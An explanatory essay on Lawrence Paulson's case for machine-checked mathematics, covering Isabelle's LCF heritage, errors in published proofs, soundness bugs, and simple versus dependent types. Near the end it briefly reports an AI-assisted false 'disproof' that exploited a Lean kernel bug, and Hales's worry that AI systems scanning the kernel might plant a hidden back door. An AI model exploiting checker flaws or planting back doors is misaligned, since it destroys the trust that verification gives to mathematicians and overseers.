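# Lawrence Paulson's case for machine-checked mathematics

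## What is machine-checked mathematics, and how did Paulson come to it?

Machine-checked mathematics consists of definitions and proofs written in a formal language so precise that a computer can verify every step. A person, or nowadays an AI system, writes the mathematics, and a program called a proof assistant checks it. To formalise a theorem is to write it and its proof in a proof assistant. Engineers use the same tools to prove that a chip design or a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification.

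Lawrence Paulson, born in Philadelphia in 1955, created the proof assistant Isabelle in 1986 and lectured on computer science at Cambridge until 2024, according to his curriculum vitae. In papers, lectures and his blog, "Machine Logic", he argues that mathematicians should write proofs that a machine can check. He also thinks the field's newcomers have forgotten its history. He has told that history several times, much of it from memory, and his versions do not always agree.

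### One small theorem

Take the statement "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Isabelle, where ∧ stands for "and" and ⟶ for "implies", a user could write:

```
lemma "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
proof
  assume ab: "A ∧ B"
  from ab have a: "A" by (rule conjunct1)
  from ab have b: "B" by (rule conjunct2)
  from b a show "B ∧ A" by (rule conjI)
qed
```

The first line is the statement. The rest is the proof, which assumes "A and B", extracts each half, and puts the halves together in the other order. The words in brackets name basic rules of logic.

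Typing these lines does not make the statement a theorem. Only the kernel, a small part of the program that applies the rules of logic, can do that. In the older systems from which Isabelle descends, the kernel would take five steps. The symbol ⊢ separates what we are assuming from what follows:

1. A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B (an assumption implies itself)
2. A ∧ B ⊢ A (take the left half)
3. A ∧ B ⊢ B (take the right half)
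4. A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A (join lines 3 and 2)
5. ⊢ A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A (move the assumption into the statement)

The last line has nothing to the left of ⊢, so the theorem depends on no assumptions. If the user had tried to join A to some unproved C, no rule would have applied and the system would have reported an error.

Nobody could do serious mathematics at this pace. In his survey *Computational Logic* (2017), Paulson noted that Whitehead and Russell needed hundreds of pages to approach 1 + 1 = 2, and that Bourbaki's definition of the number 1 expands to 4,523,659,424,929 symbols. So users rely on tactics, which are commands that break a goal into smaller goals or prove it outright. One of Isabelle's automatic tactics proves the theorem above in a single line. Users also rely on a library of definitions and theorems that other people have already formalised. In the lecture *Formalising Twenty-First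 Century Mathematics*, Paulson (2024) listed libraries of undergraduate mathematics among the contents of a proof assistant, alongside the languages for stating and proving things.

Most proof assistants also give each expression a type, which fixes the kind of thing it stands for, such as a number or a set of numbers. Types came into logic as a way to avoid Russell's paradox. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves; then R is a member of itself exactly when it is not. In the simple type theory that Alonzo Church published in 1940, a set whose elements have type τ has the different type "τ set", so nobody can write "R is a member of R". Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, implements Church's logic. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until recently) use dependent types, which can mention values, as in "matrices of size n by n".

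### The LCF approach

The British computer scientist Robin Milner devised the kernel design that Isabelle inherited. In 1972, at Stanford, Milner built a proof checker for a logic called LCF, the Logic for Computable Functions. Mike Gordon, a colleague of Milner's and later of Paulson's, described its two faults in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015). Users could not add their own proof commands, and large proofs filled the machine's memory of about one megabyte. Milner responded with a new system, Edinburgh LCF, and a new programming language, ML, to go with it.

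In ML every value has a type, and the compiler rejects programs that confuse one type with another. (These are types of the programming language, not of the logic.) Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, meaning that code outside the kernel cannot build a theorem directly. A formula such as 0 = 1 has a different type, so writing it down does not make it a theorem. The kernel supplies the axioms as theorems, along with one function for each inference rule. The function CONJ, for example, takes theorems φ and ψ and returns the theorem φ ∧ ψ. A user may write any program on top of these functions, but any value of type "theorem" that it produces must have been derived from the axioms by the rules, because ML allows no other way to make one.

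Tactics work backwards from the goal. A tactic for "and" takes the goal B ∧ A and returns the two smaller goals B and A, together with a piece of code called the validation, which calls CONJ once someone has proved both. If the tactic has a bug, the user is likely to be disappointed, as Paulson put it in 2017. At the end the system signals an error or perhaps delivers some other theorem, but never a false one.

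Because the kernel performs each step itself, the system can discard the steps and keep only the results. Gordon compared this to a lecturer who wipes a small blackboard to make room for the next part of the proof. Paulson conceded in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, since no stored proof remains for an independent program to check. Automatic methods also run more slowly because they must be built out of kernel steps. Gordon wrote in 2015 that researchers had argued for at least twenty years over whether the added assurance was worth it, and that two strong competitors, PVS and ACL2, did not use this design.

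### From Caltech to Isabelle

Paulson first encountered formal mathematics in the spring of 1977, when the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn came to Caltech to lecture on AUTOMATH, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. Paulson, then an undergraduate, attended the course and talked privately with de Bruijn, as he recalled in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH* (2021). He never ran the system, which worked only on a computer that Caltech did not have. But he read the research reports and kept asking de Bruijn how anyone could know that AUTOMATH's rules were right. De Bruijn eventually sent him a 300-page volume on the language's formal properties. It was "not the answer I wanted at all", Paulson wrote in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025).

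Paulson then earned a doctorate at Stanford on generating compilers. In 1982 he joined Milner and Gordon's LCF project at Cambridge. The logic of Edinburgh LCF lacked "or" and "there exists", so he added them, and he changed so much else that the result became a separate system, Cambridge LCF. His largest proof in it verified an algorithm for matching expressions and took 36 inductions. But the system had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so nobody could write 2 + 2 = 4 in it. In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Paulson wrote that "we were a joke" to other computer scientists.

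Meanwhile, Paulson had taken up the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. In it he found an answer to the question he had put to de Bruijn, because its rules directly express a philosophy of what a proof is. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a proof of A paired with a proof of B. Paulson worked on the theory for several years, and the first version of Isabelle, in 1986, implemented it. Then its followers adopted a narrower notion of equality, which by his account wrecked most of his work. In November 2025 he also complained of "a doctrinaire attitude bordering on a cult of personality".

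That explains why he left Martin-Löf's theory, but Isabelle's design owes more to engineering. An LCF-style system needed code for each rule twice over, once as a kernel function and once as a tactic, and adapting it to a new logic took months. Paulson wanted to add a search technique that a Polish visitor, Stefan Sokołowski, had invented, and for this he needed a method of matching formulas that the French computer scientist Gérard Huet had once explained to him. He thinks he understood about 2% of the explanation. With the method in place, he wrote in *How Isabelle emerged from the trends of the 1980s* (2022), a rule no longer had to be a program. It could be a line of text, such as

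φ, ψ ⟹ φ ∧ ψ

and the kernel needed only to fit such lines together end to end. Anyone could then add a logic by typing in its rules.

Paulson's favourite among these logics was Isabelle/ZF, based on the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory. De Bruijn, who held that mathematical objects have types by nature, loathed the idea. In Isabelle/ZF, Paulson formalised Gödel's argument that adding the axiom of choice to set theory cannot introduce a contradiction unless one was already there. He proved both main halves but could not join them inside the system, because the last step treats set theory itself as an object of study. De Bruijn had warned in 1968 that mathematicians often jump in this way from their language to a language about it. Isabelle/HOL, mainly the work of Tobias Nipkow, first appeared in 1991. Most users wanted only one logic, and by 2017 Paulson admitted that people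 hardly used Isabelle's support for many.

### The Pentium bug and a change of mind

None of this made Paulson an advocate of formalising pure mathematics. Gordon's group at Cambridge verified hardware, and some of its members despised people who spent their time on beautiful but useless theorems. "I regret to confess that I accepted this view", Paulson wrote in June 2022, in *What is the point of formalising mathematics?*, adding that he had sometimes discouraged students from such work. He even put the word "verification" into the titles of two papers on set theory. In the same post he owned up to never having verified anything like a real computer system. (That has since changed: by December 2025 he was working with Amazon Web Services on a verification that ran to 260,000 lines of Isabelle.)

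In Paulson's account, a faulty chip brought mathematics into verification. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in floating-point division, the division of numbers with a fractional part, and the recall cost the company $475 million. Proving such a circuit correct requires comparing its output with the true quotient, a real number, and verifying a chip's exponential function also requires some calculus. John Harrison, a student of Gordon's, decided to work on floating-point verification. Harrison's thesis, *Theorem proving with the real numbers* (1996), formalised limits, differentiation, integration and power series. Another of Gordon's students, Joe Hurd, formalised probability theory to verify algorithms that use simulated coin tosses.

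Harrison (1992), in *Constructing the Real Numbers in HOL*, built the real numbers in Gordon's HOL system two years before the Pentium recall. So Paulson's recollection that the Cambridge systems lacked negative numbers until the Pentium bug, which he hedged with "if I recall correctly", cannot be right for HOL. The bug more likely made existing work more urgent. Paulson's 2017 remark that verification was a priority for research funding also suggests this.

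Once the real numbers had been formalised, people went on to prove theorems with no engineering use. Harrison proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. After 2010, Paulson copied large parts of Harrison's library into Isabelle when he had no grant. His full conversion to machine-checked mathematics came with ALEXANDRIA, a six-year project that began in September 2017 with €2.4 million from the European Research Council. As he described it in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023), he planned to hire professional mathematicians, have them formalise advanced material in Isabelle/HOL and record what stopped them. He expected them to meet an obstacle they couldn't get past, but by his account they never did.

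### AUTOMATH, Mizar and the landmark proofs

Lean, a newer system than Isabelle, now has an enormous following among mathematicians, and Paulson often hears that it made formalising mathematics possible. He replied in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), "Sorry, we got there in 1968".

The year refers to AUTOMATH. Its user declares types, objects and propositions, and writes a proof as an expression that the computer can check against the proposition it is meant to prove. For example, a proof of "p implies p" is built from the function that takes a proof of p and returns it. By 1977 de Bruijn's student L. S. van Benthem Jutting had used AUTOMATH to formalise all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis*, which constructs the complex numbers from pure logic.

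Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* supports, with a qualification, Paulson's view that AUTOMATH came first. Other interactive provers preceded it, and in 1966 one of them, SAM V, helped to prove a new result in lattice theory, but AUTOMATH may have been the first to start a lasting tradition. In 2021 Paulson called AUTOMATH the first implementation of "propositions as types", the principle behind Lean and Rocq, but in 2026 he denied that it was an instance of the principle. The history helps to clarify this change of wording by distinguishing two versions of the principle. In Rocq a proposition is itself a type, whereas in AUTOMATH each proposition only has a type of proofs attached to it.

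Paulson goes further, believing that almost anything formalised today, in any system, could have been formalised in AUTOMATH. No one has tried, and he lists the obstacles: a horrible notation, no automation, and long, unreadable proofs. Landau's book was also an easy case because it is written in more detail than most mathematicians provide.

Andrzej Trybulec began Mizar in Poland in 1973. He wanted a language close to the way mathematicians write, whereas de Bruijn had looked for the smallest core that could express mathematics. Mizar lets a user combine properties freely, as in "finite abelian group", and Paulson thinks it still does this more naturally than any other system. Its users built a large library that the West barely noticed until the 1990s. Isabelle's proof language, Isar, borrows heavily from Mizar. Paulson nevertheless left Mizar out of his April 2026 history. He corrected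 the omission the next month in *Mizar* (2026), where he blamed the Cold War for its long isolation.

Paulson regards several machine-checked theorems as landmarks. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Coq to check the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map. Many people had distrusted the 1976 proof because it relied on a purpose-built computer program to check nearly 2,000 cases. Gonthier then led a team that formalised the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups whose original proof fills 255 journal pages. Thomas Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, but twelve referees could not fully check the argument. His Flyspeck project finished checking it by machine in August 2014. Paulson also lists his own work on the axiom of choice and on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

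"And yet, few mathematicians were impressed", Paulson wrote in April 2026, naming only the set theorists Dana Scott and Ken Kunen as notable exceptions. His own earlier accounts soften this impression. Paulson (2021), in *ALEXANDRIA*, said that the four colour proof attracted widespread attention, and in 2023 he recalled that the Newton Institute in Cambridge had held a programme in 2017 in recognition of such work. He also acknowledges why some mathematicians remained unmoved. The landmark proofs were long, but they dealt with fairly simple objects, such as finite groups, rather than the elaborate structures of current research. In 2021 he admitted that the charge that it was all 19th-century mathematics "stung". Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, was among those who pressed it. In December 2025 Paulson credited Buzzard's campaign for Lean, rather than ALEXANDRIA,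 with changing what mathematicians do.

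## Why does Paulson want mathematical proofs checked by machine?

Paulson has given different reasons at different times. In his 2021 lecture *Formalised Mathematics*, he said that doing mathematics by machine reveals hidden assumptions, codifies mathematical knowledge and validates dubious proofs, but that the main reason was that "Mathematicians are fallible". In June 2022 he wrote that the effort and money going into formalisation "cannot be justified on utilitarian grounds", only as science. In January 2024 he showed his evidence of mathematicians' errors again, but called it just "one reason".

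### Errors in published proofs

That evidence is page 118 of Thomas Jech's book *The Axiom of Choice*, where the footnotes list announced results that later turned out to be wrong or unproved. In 2021 Paulson also repeated a story from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about the publication of David Hilbert's collected papers. The German editors found so many errors, some of them serious, that they hired the young Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years.

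In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had already cited Jech's footnotes in an attack on program verification, as evidence of the mathematical community's strength. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read it, criticised it, generalised it and used it. DeMillo and Lipton still hold this view in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). The footnotes fit either side's argument, because Jech could list only errors that mathematicians had caught, and they don't show how many remain uncaught.

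Some errors survive for a long time. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, a January 2024 collection of short essays by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, including Paulson, the mathematician Dierk Schleicher described a theorem that Noel Baker published in 1970. It says that a function of a certain kind on the complex plane can have at most one region that it maps exactly onto itself, both forwards and backwards. Baker's proof relied on the claim that, for at least one of any two separate regions without holes, the points that the function sends into that region must form more than one piece. This is false even for the simple function e^z + z, but nobody noticed for about half a century. Baker's theorem is now an open question again, and so are several results that others had derived from it, some of them 35 years old.

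Nobody knows how common such cases are. In the same collection, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimated that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors, counting wrong proofs as well as wrong theorems. Paulson stressed that distinction, writing that although "published proofs often contain errors, theorem statements are generally correct", because mathematicians can often see what is true even when they fail to write a correct argument. If he is right, Baker's theorem is an exception, and machine checking will mostly repair the proofs of true theorems.

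The largest test so far supports him. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, and its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems were minor: typographical errors, mistakes in tables, and missing hypotheses, which Paulson's 2021 lecture called "hidden assumptions". Another 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, had to replace a published argument with a different one. Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is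 true although the proof was wrong.

### A new theorem

Experts had been reading the classification for decades, but Paulson's own best test case was a result so new that a computer checked it before referees had. It concerns Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest n for which joining every pair of n points with a red or a blue line always leaves some k points joined to one another in a single colour. R(3) is 6 and R(4) is 18, but nobody knows R(5).

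Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that R(k) is less than 4^k. A short proof of such a bound works by sorting points:

1. Put all the points in a pool, and start two empty sets, A and B.
2. Pick any point x from the pool. If it has at least as many red lines as blue to the rest of the pool, move x to A and keep in the pool only the points that a red line joins to x.
3. Otherwise move x to B and keep only the points that a blue line joins to x.
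4. Repeat until A or B has k points.

Red lines join every pair of points in A, because each new point comes from a pool of red neighbours of the earlier ones. Likewise, blue lines join every pair in B. Each round discards at most about half the pool, so 4^k points (2 multiplied by itself 2k times) are enough to fill one of the sets.

For decades nobody could replace the 4 with anything smaller. Then in March 2023 four mathematicians announced a bound of (4 − ε)^k, where ε is a tiny positive number. Their procedure chooses points more carefully and adds blue ones in large batches, and the analysis takes about 30 pages. Bhavik Mehta, a Cambridge PhD student, formalised the proof in Lean within five months. Paulson then formalised it in Isabelle, working from the article and looking at Mehta's version when he got stuck. Paulson (2025) reported in *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* that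 his proof was about 12,500 lines long.

Formalising the proof meant correcting errors and filling in omissions, though none of them endangered the theorem. The article's first lemma about the procedure holds only when one of the parameters is sufficiently large, a condition the article left out. How large depends on a second parameter, and the same threshold must work for a whole range of that parameter's values. Paulson wrote that the need for this becomes apparent only 19 pages later. In Isabelle he had to spell the condition out as six inequalities. The article also gives numbers of points by expressions such as ℓ^(2/3), which is generally not a whole number, without specifying whether to round up or down. Two inequalities that take up one line in print needed more than 70 lines of Isabelle, and Paulson followed Mehta in proving a slightly weaker version, which was enough. In his acknowledgements,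 he also mentions an error in the proofs of two later lemmas.

So the Ramsey project, like the classification, mostly exposed hidden assumptions. Its advantage was that mathematicians knew within five months that they could build on the new bound, whereas the people who built on Baker's theorem found out decades too late.

### Libraries

In 2021 Paulson aimed to codify knowledge, a goal that depends less on whether proofs contain errors. Once someone has formalised a theorem, everyone else can use it without checking it again. For example, his Ramsey proof started from an existing formalisation of graphs.

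Isabelle users keep most of this material in the Archive of Formal Proofs. An author submits a finished development, referees assess it, and it appears as a separate entry, like a journal article. In January 2024 Paulson counted over 650 entries and more than three million lines. Contributors to Lean's Mathlib instead extend and revise a single body of definitions. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, put its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, from over 700 contributors. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told the Simons Foundation in *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. One person sets out a project's structure and others fill in the gaps.

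The Archive's arrangement gives authors more freedom, but different entries can treat the same notion in different ways. In 2024, Paulson still listed organising libraries, "including variant entries", among the obstacles. Isabelle nevertheless has many classical results. According to Freek Wiedijk's list *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, 95 of the hundred have been formalized in Isabelle and 83 in Lean, though Wiedijk calls the selection rather arbitrary and most of the theorems elementary.

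Finding theorems is harder, because a theorem may go by several names, one name may cover several theorems, and "limit" means different things in analysis and in set theory. Paulson's ALEXANDRIA project built an experimental search engine for this reason. The problem remains when an AI writes the proofs. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, published on Paulson's blog in October 2026, the Isabelle researcher Dmitriy Traytel described how the AI system Claude had formalised a recent paper on financial mathematics, producing over 100,000 lines in three weeks. Traytel mostly encouraged it to keep going, but occasionally had to suggest that it look in the Archive before formalising a new concept.

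### Formalisation as an experiment

In June 2022 Paulson compared mathematical texts with whale songs, because both exist in the world and scientists can study them. Formalising a textbook therefore tests whether a particular logic can express what mathematicians write. Landau's *Foundations of Analysis* was an easy first test, and ALEXANDRIA and Buzzard's work in Lean covered harder material. Paulson thought the most basic question was whether simple or dependent types suit mathematics better.

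An experiment has to be capable of failing, and Paulson's formalisation of Gödel's work on the axiom of choice partly did, because he could not join its two halves. Both concern L, a class that contains only sets built up in stages from earlier ones:

- L satisfies the statement "every set belongs to L".
- If every set belongs to L, then the axiom of choice holds.

Concluding that L satisfies the axiom of choice takes another step. To say that L satisfies a statement, Paulson had to rewrite the statement so that "for all sets" became "for all sets in L". The second result is about all sets, so carrying it over to L would require rewriting its entire proof in the same way, and Isabelle/ZF reasons about sets, not about its own proofs. Paulson could have encoded the formulas and proofs of set theory as mathematical objects and reasoned about those, but he judged that this would make much of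 the work extremely difficult. He skipped the step, as Gödel had. In some 66 pages, Gödel never rigorously stated his main claim, that the axiom adds no new contradiction.

By January 2025 Paulson thought the larger experiment had more or less succeeded. He wrote in the Ramsey paper that it was now clear almost any branch of mathematics can be formalised, which raised the question of whether formalising more would serve any scientific purpose. He again justified the work by its usefulness, since proof assistants were always meant to help people construct proofs, but he admitted that their value to mathematicians "remains to be shown".

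Paulson's reasons are still compatible, because one can believe that machine checking catches errors and also that it takes too much work. It took a great deal of work in 2022, and Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. Four years after Paulson's remark, Axiom's staff and their AI agents needed 24 days for a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Checks that take so little work do not have to find many serious errors to be worthwhile, so Paulson's original argument, that mathematicians make mistakes, is stronger now than when he set it aside.

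### How far can anyone trust the result?

A machine-checked theorem can still mislead, most simply when its statement differs from what its author meant. Paulson gave an example in a blog post on 15 January 2026. Suppose somebody wants to assume that a particular number z is not zero, but writes "for all z, z is nonzero". Setting z to 0 gives 0 ≠ 0, which contradicts 0 = 0, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The user can now "prove" a famous conjecture in a line or two. The kernel is working correctly, because the conclusion does follow from the assumption, but the theorem is worthless because the assumption can never be satisfied.

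A wrong definition does similar damage to every theorem that mentions it. Good definitions are also hard to write. In the 2024 collection, three students who formalised a theorem about Hilbert's tenth problem in Isabelle recalled that they had to reconsider their definition of a simple computing machine five times.

Even a deliberate convention can surprise a reader. Every expression in Isabelle/HOL must have a value, so the system sets x/0 = 0. Mathlib uses the same convention. This causes no contradiction, because the rule that (x/y) · y = x applies only when y is not zero. But the equation 1/x = 0, which has no solution in a textbook, has the solution x = 0 under this convention.

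These risks grow when an AI system does the translating. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish checking a theorem from checking the written argument for it. If people have already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, any proof that Lean accepts establishes it. Checking the written argument is much harder, because the AI may have proved the theorem in Lean by a different route. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean check establishes the formal theorem, but not the reasoning in the paper. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog of Buzzard's Xena Project also advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

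A soundness bug, which lets the system accept a proof of something false, is rarer and more alarming. Isabelle had them in 2005, 2015 and 2025. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu exposed the 2015 bug with two definitions. The first defines a type T whose members are "true" and c, where c is some truth value. The second defines c as the statement "T has at least two members". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle was supposed to reject circular definitions, but it failed to detect this one because c depended on itself through a type.

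In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report. Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he was not gloating, and that for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". He conceded that Isabelle has had more such bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, two simpler systems based on the same logic, though still few.

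He did draw one lesson against Lean. Lean stores whole proofs so that independent programs can recheck them, but one of them, Nanoda, had also accepted the false disproof. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura explained that Kumar's proof had passed only in a week-old copy of Nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof, so the episode is weaker evidence than Paulson thought.

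Hales worries instead about Lean's software. For him the point of mathematics is its consistency and unparalleled reliability, and he says Lean's underlying logic is about as safe as standard set theory with some extra axioms. But the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) that Hales asked how anyone could show that AI systems that had scanned Lean's kernel for bugs had not left a hidden flaw or a back door in it.

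As a safeguard, Paulson wants people to be able to read the proof. "No need to trust the proof if you can actually read it", he said in January 2024. That may work for his 12,500 lines on Ramsey numbers, but nobody will read the 43.1 million lines of the classification. For proofs of that size, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, has a point when he writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority".

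### Proof and understanding

Some mathematicians think that checking proofs by machine does not serve the purpose of proofs. "The purpose of a proof is understanding", Efim Zelmanov wrote in the 2024 collection. If a program certified a proof in which he could see no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem "as if a computer blessing did not exist".

DeMillo and Lipton make the same complaint about quantity. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once. DeMillo and Lipton call this industrial pollution, because human attention is limited and a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have absorbed it. But the number of papers is also a reason to want machine checks, which can spare readers from looking for mistakes. Only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, by the Xena Project's count. Three of the papers without it have since been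 retracted because of a sign error.

Paulson said in 2024 that legible formal proofs can yield insights. Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, went further in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). He argues that the published form of a proof is usually unsuitable for a computer. It may be at the wrong level of generality, have its main idea buried in calculations, or contain repeated arguments whose common pattern the author missed. Whoever formalises the proof has to rethink it first, and the finished code is evidence that they understood it. The three students' experience supports this. After their project, when they saw a proof in a lecture, they asked whether they could formalise it in Isabelle instead of whether it was convincing.

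Nuccio specifies that he means formalisation by hand, which in his view has very little to do with AI. AI agents wrote the Lean proof of the classification, so his argument is no reason to think anyone now understands it better.

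## Why does Paulson prefer Isabelle to Lean?

Paulson objects mainly to Lean's logic, which has dependent types, whereas Isabelle/HOL has simple ones. He also praises Isabelle's automation and the readability of its proofs, which have less to do with types.

### Vectors of length n

A vector of length n is a list of n numbers, such as (2, 5, 1) when n is 3. Adding two vectors makes sense only if they have the same length. In Lean the length can be part of the type, so that vectors of length n have their own type, T(n). Addition takes two members of T(n) and returns another. If someone tries to add a vector of length 3 to one of length 4, Lean rejects the formula before anyone tries to prove anything about it.

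Trouble begins when the same length has two descriptions. Joining a vector of length n to one of length 1 gives a member of T(n + 1), and joining them in the other order gives a member of T(1 + n). Lean treats these as different types because of the way it computes sums. It defines addition by two rules, where S(m) stands for the number after m:

- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Since 1 is S(0), the rules turn n + 1 into S(n + 0) and then into S(n). But they cannot simplify 1 + n, because n is a variable and neither rule applies until one knows whether it is 0. Proving that 1 + n equals n + 1 takes induction, which the type checker does not perform. It accepts two types as the same only if they compute to the same form, a relation called definitional equality. This is enough for particular numbers, since 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 both compute to 4. For a variable n, the user has to prove the equation,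 use it to convert the vector from one type to the other, and then handle that conversion in later proofs.

If a type checker had to recognise every true equation, type checking would be undecidable. Suppose k is 1 if a certain computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. The checker would have to accept a member of T(k) as a member of T(1) exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Paulson wrote in April 2026 that people took undecidable type checking for granted in the early days, and that the consensus moved to definitional equality around 1990. That change wrecked his work on Martin-Löf's theory. He added that even the limited test for definitional equality is a heavy computational burden. But according to *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?* (2026), systems like Lean gain predictable type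 checking and built-in computation, though they are typically harder to implement and validate than set theory.

### The same vectors in simple types

In Church's simple type theory, a type cannot depend on a number n. Early users of Gordon's HOL system declared a separate type for each length they needed, such as word4 and word8. In 2005 John Harrison found a better way, which Paulson called ingenious in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018). Simple type theory can define a type with any given positive finite number of elements. A vector of three real numbers is then a function from a three-element type to the real numbers. A type now represents the length, and because the logic has variables that stand for types, one theorem can cover every length. The checker again rejects attempts to add vectors of different lengths.

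In this encoding, a vector of length 1 is a function from a one-element type to the real numbers, not a real number. The real line and the space of one-dimensional vectors therefore have different types. In HOL Light, Harrison's own system, users have to rewrite the real line as a space of one-dimensional vectors before they can apply the library's theorems about continuity to it. In his 2019 lecture, also called *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, Paulson listed other limitations. There are no vectors of length 0, and nobody can prove a theorem by induction on the length, because lengths are types.

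Isabelle removes most of these problems with type classes. A type class is a named list of operations and laws, and a type that satisfies the laws inherits every theorem about the class. The real numbers, the complex numbers and Harrison's vectors all count as Euclidean spaces, so one theorem covers them all, but induction on the length of a vector remains impossible.

Lean's users have a similar problem. Mathlib also represents n-dimensional space by functions from a finite type, although n is an ordinary number in Mathlib. Its documentation advises against using this space to state general theorems about smooth manifolds (spaces that look flat near every point). A theorem stated this way would not cover the tangent space of a manifold, which is modelled on a pair of n-dimensional spaces instead of one space of dimension 2n.

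A simpler solution uses neither dependent types nor Harrison's encoding. All lists of numbers share one type, and V(n) is the set of lists of length n. Then V(n + 1) and V(1 + n) are the same set, because the logic allows equal numbers to be substituted for each other anywhere. Type checking doesn't involve n, so it remains decidable. But the user has to prove that a list belongs to V(n), which a type checker could often have established automatically. Harrison rejected this approach because it leaves the type system with little useful work. Paulson wrote in 2023 that having to specify such sets was "a small price to pay for a working equality relation".

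### Buzzard's challenge and ALEXANDRIA

When ALEXANDRIA began, it was an open question whether this approach would work for modern mathematics. In his 2020 lecture *Is HoTT the way to do mathematics?*, Buzzard listed dependent types among the four things a system must have to attract ordinary mathematicians, and said this seemed to rule out Isabelle/HOL. On his blog that February, he conjectured that entire areas of mathematics were off limits to Isabelle/HOL and invited its users to prove him wrong by defining the Picard group of a scheme. Morrison (2020) passed the challenge on to a mailing list in *Why dependent type theory?*, adding that as far as he knew no other proof assistant had a definition either.

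Schemes are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. A scheme is a space made of pieces that each come from a ring, a system of things that one can add and multiply. It includes a sheaf, which gives every open region U a ring F(U) of the functions allowed there. F(U) depends on U just as T(n) depends on n, so in Lean it is naturally a dependent type.

Bordg, Paulson and Li (2022), in *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple*, made F(U) a set instead. F becomes an ordinary function that takes a region and returns a set of elements, all of one fixed type. To keep track of the many sets and operations, they used Isabelle's locales. A locale is a named collection of parameters and assumptions. Here is one for monoids, which are sets with an associative multiplication and a unit e:

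```
locale monoid =
  fixes M :: "'a set" and mult :: "'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ 'a" and e :: "'a"
  assumes closed: "x ∈ M ⟹ y ∈ M ⟹ mult x y ∈ M"
    and unit: "e ∈ M" "x ∈ M ⟹ mult e x = x" "x ∈ M ⟹ mult x e = x"
    and assoc: "x ∈ M ⟹ y ∈ M ⟹ z ∈ M ⟹
      mult (mult x y) z = mult x (mult y z)"
```

Here 'a stands for any type, and M can be any set of its elements that satisfies the assumptions. Anyone who proves the assumptions for a particular M can then apply every theorem about monoids to it. A locale can also include other locales, or the same one twice, as in the definition of a map between two monoids. Bordg and his co-authors used locales to build up from topological spaces through sheaves to schemes in 7,300 lines. They finished by proving that an affine scheme (one that comes from a single ring) is a scheme, the theorem Buzzard's group had used to test its own definition in Lean.

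Paulson later called this straightforward, but Bordg and colleagues acknowledge some awkwardness. Long lists of arguments make the formalization needlessly verbose in places, which they consider an engineering problem. Their definition of a scheme also has an extra parameter, used only to introduce a type. It is there because the definition requires a suitable ring to exist, and simple type theory can only express this for rings whose elements belong to one given type. They also did not get as far as the Picard group, so they answered Buzzard's question about schemes but not his exact challenge.

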